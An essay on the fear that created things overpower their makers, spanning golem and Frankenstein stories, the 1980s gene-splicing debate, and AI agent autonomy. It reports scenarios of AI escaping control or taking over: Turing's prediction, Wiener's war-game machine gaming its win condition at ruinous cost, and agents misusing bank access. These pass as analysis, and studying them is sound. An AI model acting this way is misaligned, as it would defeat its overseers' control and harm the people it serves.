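# Technology as servant and master: a concern in bioethics and in the debate on artificial agents

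## What the concern is and the stories behind it

The servant-to-master concern is that something people make to serve them will gain power over them. It is much older than genetics or computing, and it tends to return when a new technology seems able to act, grow or spread by itself. *Splicing Life* (1982), a US President's Commission report on the genetic engineering of human beings, discussed it in relation to biology. The concern has since returned in the debate about artificial agents, which are software systems and robots that carry out tasks for people with some independence.

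In biology, engineers might alter a microbe to break down a pollutant and release it, only for it to multiply in places where nobody wanted it and nobody can collect it. In software, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, describe an agent that a user connects to a bank account so that it can do the shopping. The same connection would also let it empty the account. This similarity does not mean that one field took the idea from the other, since both could draw on the same old stories.

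### Three ways of losing mastery

"Gaining power over people" covers several different things, and writers who share the worry often have different ones in mind.

A creation escapes when its makers can no longer correct, stop or recall it. This is loss of control in the strict sense. It can happen even if the creation has no will of its own, as with the runaway microbe.

Dependence is different because the technology still does what people tell it to do. They could switch it off at any time, but they leave it on because their work or food supply has come to depend on it. The Victorian novelist Samuel Butler feared this about machines in general.

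Another concern is concentration of power, in which a few people own the technology and use it to rule everyone else. The technology works as its owners intend, so the new master is human, and most of the people ruled never controlled the technology to begin with.

The cases differ roughly in what happens when someone tries to switch the creation off. If it has escaped control, the switch does nothing. If people depend on it, the switch works, but they cannot do without the creation. If power has concentrated, the switch works, but someone else controls it. The remedies differ too. A more reliable switch helps against escape, but it does little for a town that cannot live without the machine and may even strengthen a ruling group's control. The cases can also combine, since a creation that people depend on is harder to stop once it goes wrong.

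Some critics object to the terms "servant" and "master". They argue that anyone who fears a servant will become a master assumes that the technology ought to be a servant, and that the only alternative is to live under its rule. Parents and children are not masters and servants, and neither are people and the animals in their care. These critics think the makers' duties matter more than their rank.

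### What goes wrong in the old stories

The golem, *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.* usually appear together as stories of creations that escape human control. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues group them this way in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (2022) and use the fear's common name, the "Frankenstein complex". The grouping is fair but limited, because the makers in these stories lose quite different things.

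Aristotle's *Politics*, written around 350 BC, contains an ancestor of all these stories, but one without fear. Explaining why households keep slaves, Aristotle says that instruments can be lifeless, like a ship's rudder, or living, like the look-out man, and that a slave is a living one. He then imagines that every instrument could do its own work, "obeying or anticipating the will of others", as the poets said of the statues of Daedalus and the tripods of Hephaestus. If shuttles wove by themselves, masters would not need slaves. Aristotle, who goes on to defend slavery as natural for some people, does not ask whether a self-moving shuttle might weave something its owner never wanted. Yet the word "anticipating" leaves room for that, because an instrument that anticipates its owner's will can get it wrong.

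The golem also became a servant only in later versions of its story. Gelbin (2021), in *The Golem*, traces it to medieval Jewish mystics in the German-speaking lands, who believed that a sage could bring a silent man of clay to life with Hebrew words and would learn something of divine creation by doing so. In a letter by the Christian poet Christoph Arnold, printed in 1674, the golem does housework and grows a little every day. An amulet with the word *emet* (truth) animates it, and its maker can stop it by removing the first letter, which leaves *met* (death). But the golem of one Polish rabbi, Elias, grows so tall that the rabbi can no longer easily reach the amulet. When he tries to stop the golem, it falls and crushes him.

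From the 1830s, writers in Prague moved the tale to their own city and attached it to Rabbi Loew, a real sixteenth-century scholar who, Lüdicke notes in *Legendary Prague* (2016), probably never made a golem. In a retelling from San José State University, the rabbi takes the *shem*, a slip bearing a name of God, out of the golem's mouth every Friday before the Sabbath. One Friday he forgets, and the golem goes berserk and starts pulling up trees until he runs after it and removes the slip. Elias's method of stopping the golem would still work, but he cannot get to it, whereas Loew forgets a routine step and is able to correct the mistake.

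Not everyone has taken the tale as a warning. Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, suggested the name "Golem Aleph" for a new computer at Israel's Weizmann Institute. According to the National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot*, Chaim Pekeris of the institute agreed on condition that Scholem come to the dedication in June 1965 and explain his choice. Gelbin reports that Scholem told the audience the old golem needed the twenty-two letters of the Hebrew alphabet and the new one only 0 and 1, a change he called "progress".

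In Goethe's 1797 poem *Der Zauberlehrling* ("The Sorcerer's Apprentice"), which Carl Loewe later set to music, an apprentice left alone orders a broom to fetch water for a bath. When the bath is full, he finds that he has forgotten the word that turns the broom back into an ordinary one, and the house begins to flood. He splits the broom with a hatchet, but both halves get up and keep fetching water until the old sorcerer comes home and stops them with a few words. The broom never rebels, but it keeps following the apprentice's order after he wants it to stop, because he knows only how to start it. Some Jewish authors of the 1840s proposed that Goethe had taken the idea from the golem, which is possible but remains conjecture.

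In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein gives life to a creature and has no means of taking it back. The creature, lonely and shunned, asks him for a mate and promises that the two will hide from human company. Victor starts work on her but fears that she might "refuse to comply with a compact made before her creation", and that the pair might have children who would threaten the human species. He tears her apart while the creature watches. Later that night the creature comes to his door, addresses him as "Slave", and tells him, "You are my creator, but I am your master;—obey!"

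Victor does not obey. The creature claims to be his master but cannot make him finish the work. It can only punish him, which it does by killing people he loves. Many readers think Victor's real failing was abandoning the creature, and they read the novel as a story about neglected duty. Its name has nonetheless become a general warning about technology. In the paper *Frankenstein; or, the modern Prometheus*, Cambra-Badii, Guardiola and Baños (2021) find critics using it against robots, artificial intelligence, genetic engineering and cloning, often with the charge of "playing God", or using powers for which people lack the wisdom or the right.

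Karel Čapek took the word "robot" from a Czech word for work or servitude. In his play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, written in 1920 and published in English in 1923, an island factory ships artificial workers by the thousand. Its manager explains that the best worker is the cheapest one, so the designer left out everything that did not help with the work. Buyers also use robots as soldiers, and eventually robots far outnumber people. Helena Glory, who came to the island to improve the robots' lot, wants them to be more like human beings, so one of the factory's scientists secretly changes the formula. He alters only a few hundred robots, but these lead a worldwide revolt. The robots kill everyone except a builder named Alquist, whom they spare because he is a worker. But the formula is lost, the robots' bodies wear out, and Alquist does not know how to make more.

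The plot contains all three ways of losing mastery. A single company holds the secret of making the robots, people hand the robots their labour and fighting, and this makes it easy for the robots to escape. Čapek emphasised industry: "Those who think to master the industry are themselves mastered by it." He also called the robot "the Golem made flesh by mass production", so he drew the link to the Golem himself, unlike Goethe. In the English version, the translator merged two robot characters and considerably toned down the ending, according to Seton Hill University's page on *R.U.R.* The synopsis printed with that version says that mankind will start afresh, whereas in Gelbin's account the last human proclaims the robots masters of the world.

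### Gene splicing

DNA is a long molecule, and the order of the chemical units along it carries a cell's instructions for making proteins. Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA, means cutting DNA at a chosen place and inserting DNA from another source. Biologists use one kind of enzyme to cut the molecule wherever a particular short sequence occurs, and another kind to seal a new piece into the gap. Often they splice the piece into a small ring of DNA and put the ring into a bacterium, which copies the ring each time it divides. A bacterium that carries the human gene for insulin will produce human insulin, and so will its descendants.

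People readily applied the old stories to the technique because its product makes more of itself. *From primal scenes to synthetic cells* (Zwart, 2019) reports that the engineering approach to biology took off with these methods in the 1970s, and that in 1974 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a thorough assessment of their possible effects. Zwart, a philosopher, works on a later development of this approach, a project to build a working cell from basic components.

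A laboratory organism may be too fragile to spread far. Zwart illustrates both this reassurance and its limits with another work by Goethe, the second part of *Faust*, in which a scholar makes a tiny artificial man who can live only inside a glass phial. He would die if the glass broke, so the danger seems contained. But in Zwart's telling, Mephistopheles carries off the phial under his cloak. Fragility protects against accidents but not theft, which is why Zwart asks, "how do we control this power to control life?"

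### Artificial agents and their autonomy

Ordinary software follows steps a programmer wrote in advance. Mitchell and colleagues define AI agents as systems "capable of creating context-specific plans in non-deterministic environments". A person gives such a system a goal, and it breaks the goal into smaller tasks and carries them out in surroundings its developers could not fully predict. Many recent agents use a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, to choose their actions.

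Machine autonomy is the degree to which such a system acts without step-by-step human direction. It does not imply free will. Philosophers commonly explain agency through beliefs, desires and reasons for acting, and Mitchell and colleagues prefer to speak of autonomy because nobody knows AI systems to have mental states of that sort. They arrange systems on a scale of five levels:

| Level | What the model determines | What people still control |
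|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | The whole program |
| Router | Which path the program takes, and so when a function runs | How each function works |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and with what inputs | What functions the program performs |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, when and how, and whether to continue | What functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which the system writes and runs | Nothing, once the system is acting |

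A system that handles someone's email can have different levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, it prints a summary. A router sends complaints and invitations to different places, and a tool-calling system picks the calendar program and fills in a date. A multi-step agent keeps checking diaries and writing to people until the meeting is arranged. A fully autonomous agent writes and runs a new tool if no existing one will do the job.

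Mitchell and colleagues claim that risk to people rises with the control that people cede. To support this, they gathered statements about agents from product pages, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, identified fourteen values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and examined how the benefits and risks for each change from level to level. The argument is clearest on security. At the first four levels, developers control the code that the system can use, so they can block it from communicating with third parties, for example. An agent that writes its own code can cause a breach that no developer foresaw. Errors can also build on each other. A simple processor only displays a wrong answer, but a multi-step agent bases its next action on it.

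This is reasoning about mechanisms, without a count of accidents at each level. The main historical case in the paper is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and discovered the error. The case is a good argument for keeping a human check, but it provides little evidence about how risk changes along the scale, because those computers were not agents and only reported what they had supposedly detected.

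Harm also depends on what a system can access, not only on how much it does alone. A multi-step agent with someone's bank details could do more damage than a fully autonomous one confined to a test machine. The paper's text partly allows for this by defining full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", which is narrower than the table's description. A coding assistant that runs its own scripts inside a locked-down machine fits the table's description but may well fall outside the text's definition.

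Mitchell and colleagues conclude that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, and that semi-autonomous ones offer a better balance of risk and benefit. They see "no clear benefit" in the final step to full autonomy, although they grant that an accurate system can be more useful as its autonomy grows. Their case therefore depends on whether that step adds enough to justify giving up the remaining controls. Supporters of full autonomy think it could, by helping researchers understand human intelligence or by offsetting human error, and some expect a fully general AI to help with climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that even such a system should leave people some control, including the ability to say no while it is running.

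## The 1980s reports on genetic engineering and their answer

### An oil-eating bacterium and a letter

The microbe that eats a pollutant had a real counterpart. Each natural bacterium can break down only one component of crude oil, so crews treating a spill had to apply a mixture, and only part of the mixture survived. In 1972 the microbiologist Ananda Chakrabarty applied for a patent on a single bacterium that could break down several components. He had found a way to give it four of the small DNA rings that control the digestion of oil. A patent examiner accepted his claim to the method but rejected his claim to the bacterium, partly because it was alive.

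In *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Chakrabarty by five votes to four. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for the majority that patent law distinguishes products of nature from human inventions, and that it does not matter whether the invention is alive. Opponents had warned in briefs that genetic research could spread disease, reduce genetic diversity and devalue human life. Burger called these warnings a "gruesome parade of horribles", but also took them as a reminder that human ingenuity sometimes "seems unable to control fully the forces it creates".

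He then argued that the Court should not weigh the danger, because refusing a patent would not stop researchers and because judges were not competent to dismiss such fears or act on them. He said that was up to Congress and the executive. The four dissenters did not weigh the danger either. Justice William Brennan argued that Congress had passed special laws for plants in 1930 and 1970 and had expressly excluded bacteria from the second, so only Congress could extend patents to bacteria.

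On June 20, 1980, four days after the ruling, the general secretaries of the United States Catholic Conference, the Synagogue Council of America and the mainly Protestant National Council of Churches issued a joint letter warning of "a new era of fundamental danger". They allowed that new life forms might cure diseases or swallow oil slicks. But they pointed out that the pesticide DDT was in wide use before anyone discovered its side effects. A government can at least ban a chemical, but living things reproduce, so nobody may be able to "recall" them. They also feared whoever did manage to control such life forms, because history had shown that some people would gladly "correct" others by genetic means. They did not trust companies to put safety before profit. The letter covers two of the three ways of losing mastery, escape and the concentration of power, but not dependence.

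The President's Commission already existed, although The Christian Science Monitor's *Gene splicing*, an opinion piece of January 1983, says that President Carter created a commission in response. In May 1980 its members had decided against studying in vitro fertilisation. Genetic engineering was not among the subjects Congress had given them, but they took it up at the urging of the President's science adviser. They decided to leave out laboratory hazards, because other bodies were already dealing with them, and to concentrate on the use of gene splicing in human beings. That choice shaped much of what they concluded two years later.

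### What the Commission made of Frankenstein

In 1976, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, announced public hearings on Harvard's plan for a new recombinant DNA laboratory. He warned that the scientists might produce an incurable disease or "even a monster", and asked whether this was the answer to Dr. Frankenstein's dream. The President's Commission found the comparison to Frankenstein "quite apt" and examined the different worries people used it to express.

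Some people disliked the idea of humans creating life, even if nothing went wrong. The biologist and essayist Lewis Thomas found it unnerving that anyone could so easily tinker with something as stable as a species. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist at Caltech, had hoped in the 1960s that genetics would help those who lose in the "genetic lottery". By 1975 he doubted that humans should take charge of their own evolution and thought some knowledge might be unwanted.

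Others feared the organisms that genetic engineering might create. A Canadian journalist imagined shaking hands with an orange that quacks. A more serious worry concerned "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers broke up all the DNA of an animal cell and put the pieces into bacteria to multiply them for study. A gene that was harmless among the animal's other genes might do harm in a bacterium.

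The commissioners described two opposite fears about control. One was C. S. Lewis's thought that each new human power is also a power over human beings. The other was that even the scientists would not be in control, which the commissioners illustrated with the biochemist Erwin Chargaff's warning that nobody can recall a new form of life. They also recorded Vellucci's suspicion about the researchers' motives. He did not think they were "thinking about mankind at all". He thought they enjoyed digging and wanted to see what they could do.

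Several of these worries would remain even if every new organism stayed where its makers put it. This helps explain why, as the commissioners noticed, the debate did not die down as laboratories became safer. Instead, concerns about human and social values emerged.

### From "playing God" to the slave as master

The 1980 letter had warned of "those who would play God", and almost every popular article on the subject used the phrase. The President's Commission asked the three religious organisations to appoint scholars who could explain what was wrong with gene splicing in religious terms. The scholars said that human beings are in some sense co-creators with God, with a duty to use their powers for human benefit, and that turning away from a possible cure for hereditary disease would itself be a moral problem. They worried about particular uses, but none of them argued that gene splicing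 as such was unnatural. Pope John Paul II drew a similar line in October 1982, when he approved of gene splicing to help people with chromosomal diseases and condemned experiments on human embryos.

The commissioners had no religious prohibition to report, so they looked for other meanings of the phrase. They thought it often expresses awe at people who are close to understanding how life works. Like the discoveries of Copernicus and Darwin, those of the geneticists unsettled humanity's idea of its place in the world, but they also gave the geneticists the power to act. This awe may be justified, but it is not an objection to genetic engineering.

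The phrase may also mean that scientists interfere with nature. If interference is any change that would not have happened otherwise, an optician who prescribes glasses interferes too. If it means breaking the laws of nature, nobody can do it, and some religious thinkers would call it hubris to think anyone could. A critic who means that gene splicing goes against a purpose in nature has to say why, and the appointed scholars had offered no such reason.

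The remaining complaint was that scientists were crossing the barriers between species. Breeders already cross asses with horses to get mules, and tangerines with grapefruits to get tangelos. DNA also passes between species without human help, although the commissioners accepted Sinsheimer's point that a rare natural event might not stay harmless if people made it common. They saw nothing wrong in crossing species lines as such, but two concerns remained. A spliced organism, unlike a mule, may reproduce, and a mistake may be reproduced with it, so the consequences could "multiply beyond human control". The commissioners did not pursue the subject further because they had left laboratory and environmental hazards to others.

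The second concern was the mixing of human and animal genes, which raised the prospect of partly human creatures bred to serve. The commissioners raised the servant-to-master concern here, writing that people worry such hybrids would be like Frankenstein's monster. They added the stories of the sorcerer's apprentice and Rabbi Loew's golem, and drew from all three the lesson that order is hard to restore when a helpful creation turns out to be harmful. They found it a painful irony that "in seeking to extend their control over the world, people may lessen it." They wrote that what people make to do their bidding may rebound against them, and "the slave may become the master".

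The warning is general, but the commissioners attached it to the most remote case they discussed. A page later they said nobody would be able to make hybrids of the troubling kind in the foreseeable future. Researchers at the time were putting single human genes into mouse embryos, or fusing human and mouse cells that never grew into an animal. The self-copying microbe, the closest thing in biology to the apprentice's broom, was a much nearer prospect, but the commissioners had just passed it to another committee. Doing so may have made it easier for them to find the fear exaggerated.

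The next argument applies whether or not gene splicing produces hybrids. A critic who says that people know how to do something but lack the wisdom to do it must mean that they cannot foresee the results or could not cope with them. If this is the "rational kernel" of the warning against playing God, then the objection is to the consequences of gene splicing, not to the act itself. The commissioners still thought the warning had value. They compared it to the Socratic "know thyself", since heeding it means admitting how little one can predict and not assuming that one can plan for everything.

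This is a good reply to a slogan, because it turns a feeling into something people can investigate. But it leaves out some of what the commissioners thought important. They left open whether making a partly human creature would be wrong in itself, and if so, whether the wrong would lie in giving it only some human characteristics or in denying it the chance to be fully human. Those questions are about what the makers owe the creature, and they would arise even if the creature never caused its makers any trouble.

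### Three kinds of uncertainty

The President's Commission treated ignorance as the issue and sorted it into three kinds. One is occurrence uncertainty, which means not knowing whether something will happen, or in what sort of future. In mouse experiments of the time, for example, injected genes settled at random places in the DNA, and their activity was rarely confined to the right tissues. Drug regulators routinely deal with this kind of ignorance. Everyone agrees that a safe, effective drug is good and a dangerous one is bad, and trials help show which kind a drug is.

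Ethical uncertainty is different because people can agree about what will happen and still disagree about whether they want it. For example, further trials would not settle a disagreement about whether to make a genetic change that reliably improved memory.

Conceptual uncertainty arises when a technology changes the ideas that people use to judge it, so that they cannot simply fix a standard in advance and hold the technology to it. If engineering could greatly improve ordinary cognitive skills, the level now considered normal might come to count as a defect, and parents who had accepted it might seem negligent. The commissioners quoted the legal scholar Michael Shapiro on a similar puzzle. A society that gives university places to the most intelligent applicants would not know what to do if it could raise intelligence, because it would have to decide who deserved to become more deserving.

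The lawyer Alexander Capron, who had been the Commission's executive director, returned to the scheme in a lecture at Johns Hopkins. In *Human Genetic Engineering*, Capron (1984) argued that the dispute over laboratory microbes had mainly been about occurrence, and that the human uses would be harder to settle because they added the other two kinds. The scheme also limits what experts can do. A geneticist may be able to say that a harmful outcome has a 5% probability, but cannot determine from genetics whether that probability is acceptable.

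The commissioners did not apply their three kinds of question to the line about the slave and the master, but all three apply. Whether a creation will get out of hand is a question of occurrence. Whether it would be bad to let it make a particular decision is an ethical question, on which sensible people may differ. The conceptual question is what counts as a loss, because people who grew up with the technology might no longer see a loss in what their grandparents dreaded.

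In an objection about consequences, Chargaff had accused gene splicers of overriding the "evolutionary wisdom of millions of years". The President's Commission and Capron both answered that evolution has no plan, so there is no wisdom to override, and that a trait which helps a species in one environment can kill it in another. They also borrowed a point from the philosopher Stephen Stich, who thought that if the climate changed, rapidly altering crops might one day be the only way to prevent a famine.

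Chargaff's objection still had some force. People who carry one copy of the sickle-cell gene have some protection against malaria, and other harmful-looking genes might have benefits too small for anyone to have detected. Population geneticists therefore regarded the loss of any variant as serious. Medical geneticists were less worried, because they expected medical treatment or other changes in the environment to make up for any loss. Capron added that treating only people who were ill would hardly change how common a rare gene was. He was probably right. The medical geneticists' answer has a drawback, though, because it would leave later generations relying on the treatment.

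### The case for going ahead

The President's Commission called the fear that gene splicing would remake human beings like Frankenstein's monster "exaggerated". It found nothing intrinsically wrong or irreligious in any current or planned use, on human or other material, and did not see the "fundamental danger" described in the 1980 letter. Its several arguments are stronger together than separately.

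The first was the safety record. Nobody had found a physical injury caused by a spliced organism, and most molecular biologists had come to think their original worries were overdone. This record of about ten years is fair evidence about microbes in laboratories, but it could show little about changes to human beings, which had barely begun.

The commissioners relied on comparisons between gene therapy and ordinary medicine. A doctor might one day take out some of a patient's bone marrow, correct a gene in it and put it back. Capron thought this was the same in principle as a transplant, except that the marrow is the patient's own. In 1980 Martin Cline of UCLA had tried a similar procedure on two patients with an inherited blood disorder, one in Israel and one in Italy. Other scientists condemned him and the National Institutes of Health cancelled research funding, because his laboratory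 and animal results did not justify a trial on people. Capron pointed out that this criticism would apply to any premature experiment. Nobody needed a special ethics of gene splicing to see what was wrong, although the penalty came only after Cline had treated the patients.

The commissioners were more cautious where the comparison failed. Because a change to an egg, a sperm cell or an early embryo can pass to descendants, they wanted especially close scrutiny of any such procedure. They also argued against treating embryos in the near future. When both parents carry one copy of a recessive disease gene, each embryo has a one in four chance of having the disease. Unless doctors could safely identify the affected embryos first, they would expose three healthy embryos to the risks of treatment for every one that needed it. The Commission reached this conclusion by its method of asking what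 each use would actually do, without appealing to the idea of playing God.

The last argument was against stopping the research. Capron compared gene splicing to a key that might open great storehouses of knowledge but might also open a Pandora's box. He thought the mere possibility of harm justified public attention, but not a moratorium. The commissioners added that a ban in the United States would only send researchers and investors abroad, and they thought it better to develop the technique in a country with good regulators and a free press. They also doubted that humanity had the self-restraint to give up such a revolutionary technique.

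The commissioners conceded more with this last point than they seem to have noticed. They were answering people who feared that human beings would lose control of what they had made, and part of the answer was that human beings could not stop making it. Burger's remark about Canute has the same difficulty. In both cases the research is out of control, not the organism, and making a bacterium safe does not change that. The best defence is that people can sometimes steer research they cannot stop, and the Commission's main recommendation depends on this. It asked for a standing body to oversee the whole field, with members from many backgrounds and no dominance by geneticists. It justified this by the profound nature of the questions, not by "any immediate threat of harm".

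### What critics held against it

*Ethics of Splicing Life*, Ezekiel J. Emanuel's review in Dissent, opens with the debate on nuclear weapons. Emanuel concludes from that debate that well-meant scientific advances can give people powers so vast that they endanger basic political and social values. The comparison is awkward for the Commission because nuclear weapons are dangerous even when people control them, so evidence that spliced organisms stay contained does not answer his concern.

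The commissioners said less about the political danger. They saw no evidence that any government was using gene splicing for unacceptable political purposes, and they recommended vigilance, democratic institutions and respect for individual rights. They admitted that these safeguards would not restrain a totalitarian state unless they led to effective international rules.

Another criticism is that the Commission changed the subject. The writer in The Christian Science Monitor followed the congressional hearings on the report and was disturbed that witnesses mostly discussed how to proceed, not whether to. Evans (2001), in *Playing God?*, places this in a longer history in which the public debate about human genetic engineering became steadily thinner. Evans uses the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between substantive rationality, which means arguing about which ends are worth pursuing,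 and formal rationality, which means taking the ends for granted and looking for good means. The chapter on the Commission is titled *The "Neutral" Triumph of Formal Rationality*. According to a reviewer in The Christian Century, Evans argues that scientists who feared regulation proposed advisory bodies with no power to regulate, and regained control of the discussion with the help of the bioethicists on those bodies.

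The criticism is partly fair. The commissioners turned an objection to the act into a question about results, so anyone who objected to the act itself had to give a reason the commissioners would accept. But they also asked the religious organisations for such reasons, and two of their three kinds of uncertainty are not about means. They deliberately left out the laboratory risks, so later writers' complaint that expert review narrows the discussion to the risks scientists know best does not apply to them. *CRISPR Democracy*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, makes that complaint about the early meetings on recombinant DNA.

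The President's Commission postponed the question of what ends genetic engineering should serve. The religious leaders had asked who would determine how human good is best served. The Commission agreed that people should think carefully about the standards and objectives that ought to guide the new powers, but it left most of that thinking to an oversight body that it hoped would be created. If nobody set up such a body, or if the body dealt only with safety, the question would be dropped.

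The Metapsychology review *Playing God?* replies to Evans from the other direction, pointing out that we still have no workable idea of what "playing God" means, so the phrase is of little use in an argument. Capron had a related complaint about Jeremy Rifkin, the best-known opponent of genetic engineering. *Man-Made Life/Algeny*, Capron's review of Rifkin's book *Algeny*, objects that Rifkin argued through questions, which let him suggest things without asserting them. The 1980 letter is also full of questions, but "Who shall control genetic experimentation?" is a real question rather than a disguised assertion, and it deserved an answer.

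Some people thought the Commission was asking for too much supervision. A conference proposed a continuing national commission on such matters. Engelhardt and Davis called this perhaps the conference's most controversial recommendation, and they did not entirely support it. Engelhardt did not want the commission to be a continuing one. Davis expected hospital review boards to cope with the problems likely to arise, so a commission would have "no job to do", though one could be set up if major new problems appeared.

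Some people still objected to the act itself, and in one comparison this objection was more common among the general public than among a group of evangelicals. Christianity Today's *Should Christians Oppose Genetic Engineering?* reports on a 1987 meeting of evangelical scientists, physicians, ethicists and theologians. In an informal poll, none of them thought it morally wrong to alter human cells to treat disease, although 11% were unsure. In a national survey by a congressional research office, 42% of respondents had said it was wrong. Eight in ten of those at the meeting opposed using the technique to improve children's intelligence or physique, compared with about half of the public. One informal poll proves little about believers in general, but the participants cared a great deal about God's purposes and, like the Commission's theologians, objected to certain aims rather than to the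 technique.

Speakers at the same meeting took both sides of the argument about monsters. Lewis Bird of the Christian Medical Society attacked "unwarranted futuristic scenarios" and called gene therapy a gift of God. His talk, published as Bird (1989) in *Universal Principles of Biomedical Ethics and Their Application to Gene-Splicing*, starts from the Commission's report and then examines six common clichés and anxieties about the subject. Andrew Kimbrell, a lawyer at Rifkin's foundation, asked whether people might mix the genes of all living things "to serve whatever needs we have now". He objected to treating living things as material, and his objection would hold even if they served us perfectly.

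### Related worries in Europe and the churches

Other bodies took up genetic engineering in the same years, and some worried less about what it might create than about the people who would control it. In Recommendation 934 (1982), the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe asked for a right to "a genetic inheritance which has not been interfered with", subject to exceptions that were fully compatible with respect for human rights. This right would protect people whose genes someone else might choose, rather than guard against organisms escaping control. The President's Commission quoted the recommendation and found its key phrase vague, since some people favoured treating embryos because it offered parents an alternative to abortion. That criticism of the wording is reasonable, but while the Commission proposed a committee, the Assembly had at least proposed a legal limit on what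 one generation may do to the next.

The National Council of Churches, one of the three bodies behind the 1980 letter, kept its promise to study the matter further. In the introduction to its policy statement, the National Council of Churches (1986) wrote of "new problems for environmental control, commerce and government policy", and said that Christians should form their opinions from scientific data as well as faith. This is closer to the Commission's language than to the letter's "fundamental danger".

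The World Council of Churches had started earlier than any of them. Its report on biotechnology (World Council of Churches, 1989) traces the council's work to a 1973 meeting in Zurich, where 30 biologists, doctors, ethicists and theologians discussed prenatal testing and the prospects for genetic therapy. The council's 1982 report *Manipulating Life* had an appendix on the ethics of experiments with hybrids, which the President's Commission cited just after its own passage on the slave and the master. The Commission also quoted the council on a "grave hazard", that people would deliberately make disease-causing microbes for war or terrorism. This hazard differs from the one in the slave and master passage, because such a microbe would be doing what its makers wanted.

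## The view that a powerful creation can escape its makers

### Life that nobody can recall

In the warning that the President's Commission quoted, Chargaff said that people can stop splitting the atom, visiting the moon or using aerosols, but "you cannot recall a new form of life." Khan (2008), in *then your eyes shall be opened, and ye shall be as gods*, quotes a harsher remark, in which Chargaff called genetic engineering "an irreversible attack on the biosphere."

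In the early 1970s, researchers planned to splice SV40, a virus that causes cancer in mice and hamsters, into a bacterium closely related to one that lives in people. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacterium got out and made billions of copies of itself and its new gene. Nobody knew whether the bacterium could infect people, and such doubts led biologists to pause some experiments voluntarily in 1974.

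Simple arithmetic makes the danger look enormous. In ideal conditions a gut bacterium can divide about every 20 minutes, or 72 times a day. If every cell survived and kept dividing at that rate, one bacterium would become 2⁷² cells in a day, or about 4.7 × 10²¹. At roughly a trillionth of a gram each, they would weigh nearly 5,000 tonnes, and they would outweigh the Earth before the end of the second day.

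Bacteria never get far along this curve. A litre of rich broth holds roughly a trillion of them, which a single cell would reach after about 40 doublings, or 13 hours. By then food and oxygen are running out and waste is building up, so growth stops. Outdoors there is usually much less food. Other microbes compete for it, and viruses and single-celled predators kill many of the cells.

An escaped bacterium therefore needs a niche, a place where its kind can at least replace its losses. Since each cell divides into two, the population holds steady if half of the new cells die before dividing. A small difference in this death rate can determine whether an escape goes unnoticed or becomes impossible to undo. If 55% die, each cell leaves 0.9 successors on average, and a million escaped bacteria dwindle to about one in some 130 generations. If 45% die, each cell leaves 1.1, and a single bacterium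 whose line survives the risky first generations could have a million descendants after about 145.

Laboratory strains usually survive poorly outside the laboratory because they are used to warmth and plentiful food, and copying extra DNA takes energy. But the commissioners noted that an organism that finds a niche may survive "and even evolve", and evolution could make a strain better able to persist. Chargaff also asked about bacteria exchanging genes in the human gut. If they do, a spliced gene could outlast the bacterium that carried it out of the laboratory.

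His claim that nobody can recall a form of life is a little too strong. In 1980 the World Health Organization declared that smallpox was gone from nature, after a worldwide campaign. But the smallpox virus lived only in people, its victims were easy to recognise, and there was a vaccine. A bacterium established in the soil would offer none of these advantages.

### Turing, Wiener and Good on thinking machines

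In 1951 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, predicted that machine thinking, once it had started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control". The computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes this in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* as a warning about losing control altogether. In another passage from 1951, quoted by Wilks (2019) in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing considered whether people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, though he thought that even then they should feel "greatly humbled". Turing doesn't explain in either passage why a machine that thinks better than people would take control of them, or why turning off the power might fail.

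Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, gave reasons for thinking that a powerful creation could escape its makers. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, he began a speech in late 1959 with Samuel Butler's prediction, then almost a century old, that machines would come to rule people. The prediction had not come true, but Wiener thought the rapid advance of machines had changed the situation. In the published version, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he observed that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He reasoned that a clever Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman must often have managed his master instead of obeying him.

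Wiener's comparison of an intelligent machine to an enslaved philosopher is weak, because the philosopher had wishes of his own before he was enslaved, whereas a machine gets its aims from its design and training. Its intelligence need not make it resent orders. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later proposed the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If this is right, a highly intelligent machine could be perfectly obedient, and Wiener's maxim that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together is wrong. Such a machine could also pursue a foolish goal.

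Wiener imagined a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the rules for winning differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing everything its owners care about, including national survival. He compared this to the sorcerer's apprentice, 22 years before the President's Commission used the same story to discuss genetic engineering, though no source shows that the commissioners took it from him. Wiener also worried that a learning machine might find strategies its programmers had not foreseen, and find them faster than they could follow.

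I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, predicted in a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, that a good enough machine would design a better one, which would lead to an "explosion". He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, so the important thing was to give machines "the aim of serving human beings". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that far surpasses humans in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

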